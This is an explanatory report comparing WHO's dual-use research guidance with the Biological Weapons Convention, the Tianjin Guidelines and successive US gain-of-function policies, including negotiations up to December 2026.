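# The WHO framework for dual-use life sciences research compared with the Biological Weapons Convention, the Tianjin Guidelines and national policies

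## The WHO framework and its main concepts

Dual-use research is scientific work with peaceful aims whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. In 2001, for example, researchers trying to control mice as pests reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a viral disease of mice, more virulent. Others could read the report and perhaps misuse the result.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has since issued guidance on how governments, scientists and others might handle such work. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the WHO framework for short, uses mousepox to illustrate how research can go wrong through a finding that nobody anticipated. It also covers accidents, such as laboratory infections, and well-meant applications that turn out badly, such as the approved release of an organism with a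 gene drive (a genetic change built to spread through a wild population). Finally, it covers deliberate misuse, such as the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

The WHO framework is non-binding and addresses an unusually wide range of people. Several other instruments apply to the same research. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological and toxin weapons. The Tianjin Guidelines of 2021 are ten voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. National policies determine which experiments need review or cannot receive public funding, and the United States replaced its policy in July 2026. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) develops standards and tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

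### The terms, and the trouble with "dual-use"

Four terms recur throughout the field, and WHO defines them roughly as follows:

- Biosafety is the set of containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release.
- Laboratory biosecurity is the protection and control of biological agents, and of the data, equipment, skills and information that go with them, against unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release.
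- Dual-use research is research for peaceful and beneficial purposes that could yield knowledge, methods, products or technologies that someone could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants and agriculture, or the environment.
- Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the narrower class that someone could easily misapply to do harm with little or no modification.

The last two differ in degree, and WHO sets no list or threshold to separate them. The document describes seven types of experiment that the US National Research Council singled out for review in 2004, but WHO does not adopt them as a test. Its stated concern is that lists go out of date because science moves quickly. WHO leans towards risk-based oversight, which considers the likely consequences of the work, rather than list-based oversight, which starts from named agents or experiments.

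WHO uses "biorisk management" as the umbrella term for all of this, partly because the narrower terms don't have the same meaning everywhere. "Biosafety" in environmental protection concerns the effect of genetically modified organisms on biodiversity, "biosecurity" in farming means keeping out pests and diseases, and some languages have a single word for biosafety and biosecurity. An umbrella term is also practical because one measure often deals with several risks, as when a locked freezer stops both careless visitors and thieves.

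WHO also thinks the older usage is too tied to the laboratory. People who collect samples from wild animals can catch or release a pathogen in the field, and such accidents have happened during large sampling efforts. Biosecurity now also has to cover risks from insiders, do-it-yourself laboratories and cyberattacks on genomic databases.

The WHO framework is most critical of the term "dual-use". It argues that, in practice, policymakers have applied the term mainly to the deliberate misuse of dangerous pathogens, which leaves out neuroscience, genome editing platforms, and neighbouring fields such as artificial intelligence and chemistry. The term also suggests that a technology has two uses when it may have many. It doesn't account for the possibility that the same piece of research could lead to reckless or negligent misuse as well as deliberate misuse.

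This only partly solves the problem, because WHO keeps the term and still defines dual-use research by intentional misuse. The framework as a whole also covers accidents and inadvertent misuse, through its broader concept of biorisk. But a committee set up using only the definition of dual-use research could miss carelessness because it would be looking for malice.

### How the framework works

Biorisk management has three pillars: biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Many countries regulate biosafety and several have laws on biosecurity, but as of 2022 few had legislation explicitly about dual-use research.

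To guide decisions across all three, WHO sets out nine values and principles:

1. health, safety and security
2. responsible stewardship of science
3. integrity
4. fairness
5. openness, transparency, honesty and accountability
6. inclusiveness and collaboration
7. social justice
8. intergenerational justice
9. public education, engagement and empowerment

These principles are hard to disagree with but too general to apply on their own, so the commitments attached to them are more specific. Responsible stewardship, for instance, includes a multidisciplinary review of whether the risks are proportionate to the benefits, whether a less risky form of the research would work as well, and whether the scientists should change the design or the publication plan. Openness includes a commitment to make scientific information accessible, except on rare occasions when sharing it widely would threaten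 safety or security. WHO accepts that openness and security will sometimes conflict. It does not rank them, and recommends only that decision-makers act openly and be accountable for their decisions.

The practical part of the document gives examples of tools for ten kinds of stakeholder. Four carry out, host, fund or publish the research: scientists, research institutions, funders, and journals with their editors. The other six are governments, international organisations, standards bodies, educators, private companies, and civil society together with the public. Scientists are the first line of control because they design the work, and their employers are the second. Funders can ask about misuse on application forms, attach conditions to grants, and review the existing grants of institutions that fail in their duties. Editors can ask for changes to a manuscript or decline to publish it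 in full. Governments are ultimately responsible for setting standards.

WHO then turns the material into six steps: assess risks and benefits, identify the values and goals, work out who else has a stake, choose tools, implement them, and review the result. WHO gives seven of the ten groups a checklist based on these steps and encourages the other three to design their own.

Suppose a university uses the framework's checklist for research institutions to review a proposal similar to the mousepox work, a pest-control experiment with an animal virus. It first collects information on the work's purpose, its possible benefits, and the harm it could do to people, animals, plants and the environment. If the scientists have done a risk assessment, the university decides whether it agrees with their conclusions and with how often they plan to revisit them. It then considers whether someone could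 misuse the data or methods, whether a different organism or design would be safer, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether the research should happen at all. The university also checks whether its staff are qualified, who may have access to the project, and whether export controls apply.

Next, the institution identifies the relevant values, which here would probably mean weighing safety against openness. It lists outsiders with a stake, such as the funder, journals and government, and plans how to communicate the risks to them. To choose tools, it checks whether it has a biosafety officer or committee, staff training, a system for reporting incidents, health monitoring for exposed staff, audits, and a confidential channel for concerns that protects both the person who complains and the person accused. WHO notes that only abandoning the work would reduce the risk to zero. Implementation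 then requires money, a realistic timetable and support from the people involved.

The last step is review, and WHO advises checking the safeguards regularly during the work and adapting them when unanticipated findings require it. This may be the most important step when a result is unexpected, as in the mousepox experiment, because the committee that approved the proposal could not have considered that result.

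A conscientious university would benefit considerably from this exercise, but the checklist has no scoring, no point at which the work must stop, and no rule for settling disagreements between the university and its scientists about the risk. The central task is weighing the research's risks and benefits, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), no international standard for doing so yet exists. The checklist also does not require the university to tell anyone outside about a risk. WHO's checklist for private companies includes a question about which government agencies a company should notify, but the checklist for institutions has no equivalent.

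WHO supplies seven practice scenarios on subjects including gene therapy, DNA synthesis, gene drives and a mobile public health laboratory. Three case studies cover real research: the chemical synthesis of poliovirus, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and environmental surveillance for Nipah virus.

### Why guidance and not rules

Experts wrote the WHO framework without negotiations between states. In 2020 WHO's Science Division held three dialogues, one with science academies, one with editors and publishers, and one with research donors. Expert working groups then drafted the values, the tools and the material on education, and participants in a September 2021 consultation adopted the values (WHO, 2021). WHO posted a draft online for three weeks of public comment in February 2022 and published the final text that September. The framework is much broader than its predecessor,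 a 2010 guidance document that focused on infectious agents and toxins.

WHO says it offers only guidance because countries differ in their resources, the research they do, the risk they will tolerate and their existing regulation, which ranges from elaborate systems to none. No single model could fit them all, so WHO provides shared principles and tools from which each country picks what suits it. The text is "not intended to be prescriptive" and sets no specific standards for governance. The speed of the science is another reason to offer only guidance, since WHO expects governance to need regular revision.

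This argument is stronger for differences in expertise than for differences in risk tolerance. A rule requiring a specialist committee in every institute would be unworkable in a country with hardly any specialists. But WHO observes that an accident or an act of misuse can rapidly affect distant communities, so a country that accepts a high risk is also accepting it for other countries.

Countries with different means can still meet a common minimum. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to adopt effective laws against the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors, but each state writes its own laws. WHO could have proposed a similar minimum for dual-use research, for example that every country name a responsible body, without imposing a single model.

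Currently, no government has to adopt the framework, no institution has to run the checklist, and nobody has to report having done either. Transparency is therefore voluntary, even though Madad and Lentzos (2024), in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management*, called it key to the entire framework of responsible research. Syra Madad sits on WHO's advisory group for the subject, and Filippa Lentzos was rapporteur of the working group that drafted the values.

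The WHO framework includes a sample grid to show how a country might compare its options. The grid scores three tools against six goals, including fewer accidents and fewer opportunities for malicious misuse. Government oversight and reporting requirements score higher than a scientific society's code of conduct on all six. WHO labels the scores illustrative, so they are not evidence of effectiveness, but they suggest that the drafters expected oversight and reporting requirements to achieve more than a code of conduct.

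WHO's best reply is that lack of awareness is a bigger obstacle than deliberate non-compliance. It calls this a chronic and fundamental problem, as many life scientists have no training in biosecurity and have never come across the BWC. A legal duty has little effect on people who do not know it applies to them. This argument seems right but incomplete, because WHO also counts the scarcity of national legislation among the core gaps and holds that bottom-up efforts need awareness or incentives from above. On that reading, the framework is a starting point for national rules, and its success depends on whether countries write them.

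### What has followed since 2022

Uganda volunteered to pilot the framework. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024) describes the project, which the Office of the Prime Minister coordinated and Canada's foreign ministry helped to fund. It began in October 2023 with a survey of 36 organisations, including government agencies, universities, healthcare providers and companies. Four in five did not know the framework. More than half of the respondents reported a low understanding of dual-use research, although 67% of the organisations had over ten years of research experience. Respondents were much more familiar with biosafety, and reported having biosafety officers and physical access controls. The organisers chose the organisations deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages describe only those 36 and not Ugandan science as a whole.

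Surprisingly, about 83% of respondents believed that their organisation was working on dual-use research projects. The organisations' work ranged from HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis to livestock health and nutrition. Uganda may have a great deal of research that someone could misuse, but it seems at least as likely that WHO's definition is so broad that people new to it see dual-use research everywhere. A category that covers five in six organisations does little to help a regulator decide where to look first, which a narrower class such as DURC ought to do.

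Three workshops followed, with 160 participants in all. Participants found that Uganda lacked the laws, regulations and policies to monitor dual-use research, and called for faster passage of a biosafety and biosecurity bill. They also proposed making an inventory of existing dual-use research and requiring WHO's training before research protocols could be approved. The Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation agreed to lead the work, with the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology as technical authority. Uganda's response suggests that the voluntary framework can prompt countries to seek binding law but cannot substitute for it.

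It is unclear whether the prompt worked. ThePrint's *Uganda commits to Responsible Life Sciences Use, receives support from 50 stakeholders* gave 2025 as the expected date for full operation. As of May 2026, the pilot report was the latest publication on Uganda on the project's web page, WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*.

Elsewhere the activity has mostly been awareness-raising. WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) reports that WHO briefed 66 laboratory scientists and experts in India online in December 2024. A standalone WHO Academy online course teaches people to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of misuse, and InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research* lists it as available in several languages. In September 2025, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, WHO met major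 journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare how they screen papers, including through author declarations. These activities address lack of awareness, which WHO considers the fundamental problem, but they are not evidence that any laboratory or journal has changed its practices.

WHO has also set up a standing advisory group, known as TAG-RULS DUR. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists 20 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. They include a Ugandan government commissioner who worked on the pilot, and staff of two institutions that helped to develop the Tianjin Guidelines. The group first met in January 2024 and held four more meetings over the following year. It identifies gaps and recommends priorities to WHO, but has no power over governments or laboratories. Its terms of reference also allow it to advise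 on a reporting mechanism if WHO requests it.

The February 2026 questions and answers, which WHO prepared with the group's advice, expand on some roles that the original text covered only briefly. They describe the duties of laboratory leaders more fully and include young people as a separate stakeholder group. WHO also states that the framework does not explicitly mention biodefence (research meant to protect against biological attack) but that its tools apply equally to it. The first claim is not quite accurate, because the 2022 text names biodefence laboratories among the settings where risks can arise, though it has no separate checklist for them. The questions and answers also describe a forthcoming Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET), which governments could use in shaping laws and guidelines, but it was not among the publications on the project page in May 2026.

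WHO also promised to evaluate the evidence on managing biorisks, new science and users' experience about three to five years after publication, and to use the findings to review the framework. That period runs from September 2025 to September 2027. There is no public sign that the evaluation has begun. Neither the 2026 questions and answers nor the project and advisory group pages mention it. WHO may have started internally, and it could draw on the Uganda pilot.

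Evidence from other countries will be harder to find, since nobody has to report that they use the framework. The nearest substitute is the joint external evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's capacity to deal with public health threats, which covers biosafety and biosecurity. Uganda's 2023 evaluation found no comprehensive legal framework for either.

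## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Tianjin Guidelines

The WHO framework lets governments decide what to forbid, whereas every state that joins the Biological Weapons Convention accepts a ban on biological weapons. The ban binds states and applies to individual scientists only through national law. The Tianjin Guidelines give scientists non-binding advice, which universities and professional bodies can include in their own codes of conduct.

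### What the treaty bans

By August 2025 the convention had 189 states parties and only eight states remained outside it, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events publishes the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain:

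- microbial or other biological agents, or toxins of any origin, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes"
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict"

Analysts call the test in the first item the general purpose criterion. It contains no list of pathogens. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the treaty bans everything relevant unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A vaccine manufacturer may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but a government with tonnes of them and no matching medical programme would be in breach.

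The BWC bans material based on its intended purpose, so it avoids the problem that WHO sees in lists and already covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. However, applying the ban requires judging why someone holds the material, and two governments can disagree about the same stock.

Article I does not mention research. The activities it bans start with development, and the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins. Article I also does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans.

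### A hard case: defensive research

A military laboratory might fear that an adversary could make a strain of a pathogen that defeats the existing vaccine. To test the vaccine, its scientists might make a small amount of such a strain, which may be identical to what an attacker would make.

Article I allows a laboratory to hold a strain for protective purposes, in no greater quantity than its tests require, but prohibits holding the same strain if the government intends to use it in a weapon. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported a similar case, in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain, first made by Russian scientists, to test the American vaccine. US officials considered the plan defensive and therefore legal.

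Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that the same equipment and processes can be used to make a medicine or weaponise a pathogen, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. The size of a stock is also weaker evidence of its purpose in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small one. Secrecy makes legitimate research even harder to identify, and defence laboratories have reasons for secrecy even when their work is legitimate.

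Research that is lawful under the convention may still be a bad idea. Compliance with Article I does not depend on whether the knowledge is worth the danger, whether a harmless substitute would have answered the question, or whether the scientists should publish. The mousepox experiment was a peaceful pest-control project, so it raised no problem under the treaty, before or after the surprising result. No article specifies which experiments a laboratory should review, who should review them or whom to warn.

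### Transfers, national laws and cooperation

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention extends the ban by forbidding states to transfer the banned items to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also forbids them to help, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire the items.

Article IV requires each state to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. These national measures extend the treaty's prohibitions to private companies and individual scientists. Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each state's constitutional processes, so a state can plausibly claim to comply by passing a criminal law on weapons, without any review of research. One could still argue that "prevent" requires some oversight of dual-use research, since a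 government that never examines its riskiest laboratories can do little to prevent banned activities there.

In return for accepting the convention's prohibitions, states gain a right under Article X to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. They also undertake to facilitate that exchange. *BWC Article X* (2025) observes that each state decides for itself how far this duty extends and what counts as compliance.

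Articles III and X are in tension whenever a country applies to import equipment that could serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme. CBW Events describes a long-standing split between states that regard sanctions and refused export licences as contrary to Article X and states that stress how hard it is to control goods with both peaceful and hostile uses. The treaty has no body that could settle such a dispute.

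UN Security Council Resolution 1540 supplements Article IV by requiring national laws against the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors (people or organisations that do not act under a state's lawful authority). The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all UN members, including those outside the BWC. The resolution also covers nuclear and chemical weapons, and forbids states to support non-state actors in acquiring any of the three.

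Resolution 1540 is more specific than Article IV about the controls that should back up those laws. States have to account for and physically secure sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports and transit. A Security Council committee collects national reports but does not inspect laboratories. The states' duties overlap with laboratory biosecurity, because a locked and inventoried pathogen collection is harder to steal from. They do much less to address the risk that legitimate research on a lawfully held sample will yield a dangerous result.

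### How states deal with compliance

The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation to verify compliance, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. States spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States refused to support it.

Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because peaceful and hostile work look so alike. States are also wary of letting outsiders into their biodefence laboratories. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* adds that on-site inspection meets resistance because the laboratories use proprietary technology and staff can clean them quickly.

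This seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, yet it has inspectors. They can compare a site's stocks, equipment and records with its declared work, even though they cannot observe intentions. Biological inspections would probably be better at reassuring states about honest programmes than at catching a careful cheat, but they would still improve on the present system.

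At present, states mainly rely on telling each other what they do. In 1986 the Second Review Conference agreed on annual exchanges of information, known as confidence-building measures, "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as a United Nations background paper records. The forms cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant legislation and vaccine plants. Each state should submit its return for the previous calendar year by 15 April. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat, also welcomes late returns, according to its *How to submit*. States last revised the forms in 2011, and a United Nations briefing in August 2025 described those changes as minor.

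In practice, states treat submitting confidence-building returns as voluntary, and those that do not take part face no consequences. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues consider the system promising but criticise low participation, doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, little analysis of the contents, and restricted access to many of them. Restricted access matters for dual-use research because outside scientists are among the people best placed to notice that a declared project looks odd.

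Some governments have tried to go further with voluntary transparency measures, which give other states evidence of compliance. CBW Events (2025) reports that supporters see these measures as a way to test ideas for future verification, while critics think they distract from negotiating it.

A state with a specific suspicion can use Article V, under which parties consult one another to solve problems, or Article VI, which allows it to complain to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, alleging that US-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Fluegel describes Russia's campaign about the laboratories as disinformation. A consultative meeting that September reached no agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it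 and the other ten members abstained.

The allegations were weak, so the outcome was unsurprising. But a well-founded complaint could also fail, because each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own laboratories.

### The working group since 2022

The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 created a working group, open to all parties, to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, confidence-building and national implementation. The conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support cooperation under Article X.

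The draft report's main proposal on verification is only that the next review conference establish another open-ended group to develop measures on compliance and verification. States are not close to agreeing on inspections. In February 2026, CBW Events found a clear consensus for creating the group, but not on what it should discuss. Some delegations insisted that effective verification must be legally binding, while others wanted to explore combining binding and non-binding measures. The United States proposed confining the discussion to Article I and Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X.

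The scientific mechanism is more developed. A large Review Group would be open to experts from all parties, a Reporting Committee of up to 25 would do the detailed work, and temporary groups could take up particular topics. By August 2026 delegations had agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. Governments could then learn much sooner that a new technique had made some kind of experiment more dangerous. The mechanism would advise states but not review experiments. In February delegations could not agree whether the text should name the bodies the mechanism might work with, such as WHO.

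The group works by consensus, and its timetable has slipped repeatedly. Many states hoped to adopt the two mechanisms at a special conference in 2025, but Russia objected in December 2024. The group then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The annual meeting of the parties that December could not address the delay because it adopted an agenda but no programme of work, and so became purely procedural (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). According to CBW Events (2025), none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position.

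Progress in 2026 was faster. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports the secretariat's calculation that delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft by the end of August. But this figure includes passages agreed only in informal talks, and no state has to stand by any passage if the whole report fails. The remaining text also covers some of the hardest political questions, including sanctions, the role of consensus, and how much the annual meeting may decide between review conferences. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes controls on transfers as deeply contested.

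CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, although its daily reports show that the United States also withheld agreement on several points. One was whether donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, may pay into a cooperation fund.

The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. In an opening video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the group adopts its report, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 will decide what to do with it. If it doesn't, many states may be unwilling to spend another four years on the effort. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022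 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### The US proposal for AI-assisted verification

President Donald Trump made a proposal outside the working group on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol. Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

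The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the US government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. Instead, it held a lunchtime side event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the discussion questions.

At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their confidence-building forms, flag potentially problematic research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. On verification, The Trench quotes him as saying only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". His closing call for effective verification did not mention AI.

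Some of these ideas are useful even without a verification system. Software could compare states' declarations with scientific papers and commercial data in many languages to find discrepancies without a site visit. It could not complete an incomplete declaration, and people would still have to argue about the purpose behind a discrepancy.

Fluegel thinks the technical objections overlook the speech's political importance, and that other states should have used it as an opening to draw the United States back into the treaty's work. This was a reasonable hope in December 2025. Since then the United States has tried to narrow the scope of the verification talks, and in August 2026 it raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". Neither action suggests that the speech changed the US negotiating position much.

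### The Tianjin Guidelines

The BWC's parties have long seen codes of conduct as a way to reach scientists, whom the treaty does not address. Their 2006 review conference recognised the value of such codes for raising awareness and urged states to support them. In 2016, China and Pakistan submitted a working paper on a model code.

Three organisations developed this idea into the present text: Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. They drew on the 2016 paper and on discussions among BWC parties, and held two workshops with university and industry scientists from four continents. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the finished guidelines. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*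 (2021) then presented them to the BWC's parties.

The ten principles cover:

1. Ethical standards: respect human life and use biology for peaceful purposes.
2. Laws and norms: know and follow the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. Responsible conduct: protect scientific integrity and be aware that biology has hostile uses.
4. Research participants: protect the welfare of human and non-human subjects.
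5. Research process: identify and manage risks, with oversight mechanisms to help.
6. Education and training: teach scientists the relevant law and norms, and train them regularly in ethics.
7. Dissemination: weigh the benefits of publishing against the possible harm.
8. Public engagement: explain the science and respond to people's concerns.
9. Institutions: monitor, assess and reduce the risks of misuse.
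10. International cooperation: share good practice and help to respond to threats.

The Tianjin Guidelines use the term "scientists" broadly, to include people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological work. In line with the BWC, they focus on intentional misuse, although they describe preventing unintentional harm as equally important.

The fifth principle goes furthest beyond the treaty. Under it, scientists should "consider potential biosecurity concerns at all stages of scientific research", which would include when a pest-control experiment produces a deadlier virus. The military laboratory with its vaccine-resistant strain would also have to consider risk throughout the project, even if its purpose was lawful. But the principle does not specify which risks should stop an experiment. Under the seventh principle, scientists and journals should "strike a balance" between benefit and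 harm when they publish, but they also have to decide for themselves where that balance lies.

This vagueness is partly deliberate. The drafters wanted principles that institutions in very different countries could build into their own codes, and detailed rules would have suited fewer of them. Copying out the ten principles changes very little unless a university also adds the missing detail, which it can do by naming a committee and giving it the power to halt work.

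China and Pakistan asked the 2022 review conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. They argued that this would advance the treaty's aims and that a process based on science and broad participation can strengthen biosecurity governance. Endorsement would have given scientists and deans a reason to take the guidelines seriously, though it would not have made them binding. The two countries also proposed that states share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report the results to the 2027 conference.

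The 2022 conference ended without endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines, even though the United States then supported them. By December 2025 the US delegation had changed its position and could not accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines without mentioning any others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which attributes the change to national politics.

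The objection has some merit, since the WHO framework now addresses many of the same issues and a treaty body need not promote a single text. But the obvious remedy would be to add other texts to the paragraph. In August 2026 the United States instead proposed deleting the sentence that mentions the guidelines. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them. China, which had already given up "endorse", said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

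The difference between these verbs will hardly matter to a working biologist. The proposal to exchange experience and report back might have mattered more, because it would have produced some evidence of how institutions use the guidelines. Without it, no institution has to report whether it has adopted them, and there appears to be no central record of those that have. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has endorsed the guidelines, but its endorsement does not show that laboratories have changed their codes or conduct.

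## How national policies define and control research of concern

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Tianjin Guidelines specifies which experiments a laboratory should have to justify or abandon. National governments decide this, and their approaches differ widely. The United States has issued five policies since 2012, and in July 2026 it moved from reviewing the riskiest experiments to refusing to fund them. Canada licenses laboratories by law, regardless of who funds the work, while Germany relies mostly on advisory committees.

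### How the US definitions developed

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004, three years after the mousepox paper. It proposed that experts review in advance any experiment that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
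3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen more transmissible
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The list names no pathogens, so a committee could have applied it to mousepox. But these were only recommendations, and the government did not adopt a general policy until after a public dispute about bird flu. In 2011 it emerged that two projects had made the H5N1 virus able to spread through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had paid for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the common use of "gain of function" to that dispute. Strictly, the term covers any genetic change that gives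 an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such changes often occur naturally, and the difficulty since then has been defining which ones are dangerous.

The US policy of March 2012 required review of research only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility. The work was classed as dual-use research of concern (DURC) if officials judged that someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for finding such research, through a review committee and a designated contact person.

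Scientists could check the list of agents quickly, but it left out many, including all coronaviruses and the mousepox virus.

The 2017 P3CO guidance had no list of agents. It applied to research likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a pathogen that an experiment has made more transmissible or virulent and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The health department had to review such projects before funding them. Klotz and Koblentz, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the department's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

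In May 2024 the White House merged these policies into one with two categories. Category 1 covered DURC and listed many more agents than before. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed a further review by the funding department. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that the new rules also put more emphasis on risks to plants and animals and gave research on extinct pathogens the highest level of scrutiny. They quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of US policy, who gave the new version an A minus for being clearer and more specific.

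The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but it never took effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement came more than ten months late. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" abroad in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States while the policy was being revised or replaced. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025).

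### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 12-page document dated 20 July that the White House released on 28 July. It bars federal funding for DGOF research, which it defines by a two-part test. The research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

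1. enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of spreading it
5. altering its host range or the tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
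7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The danger can come from information as well as from a microbe.

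The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, so the new policy still has a list of experiments, but it no longer has a list of agents. It now defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious material capable of harming any living thing or of spoiling food, water or equipment. Much microbiology research fits that definition, so the policy relies on the test of societal consequences to separate dangerous research from routine work.

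Whether the policy would cover the mousepox experiment depends on this second part. The modified virus was more harmful to mice and killed some vaccinated animals, which would satisfy at least two of the outcomes. A deadlier mouse disease would probably not disrupt a health system. But the paper also suggested a way to alter related viruses that infect people. Reviewers could read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether that information poses a significant danger.

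Besides DGOF research, the policy creates a category of "potential" DGOF research, which could result in one of the seven outcomes and in serious societal harm. Agencies may fund this work if a new review body finds that it does not meet the full definition of DGOF research. To count as "potential", the research must have a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome. Outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely are excluded. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the threshold for outright prohibition, so an experiment with a one in ten chance of making a virus more transmissible could plausibly fall on either side of it.

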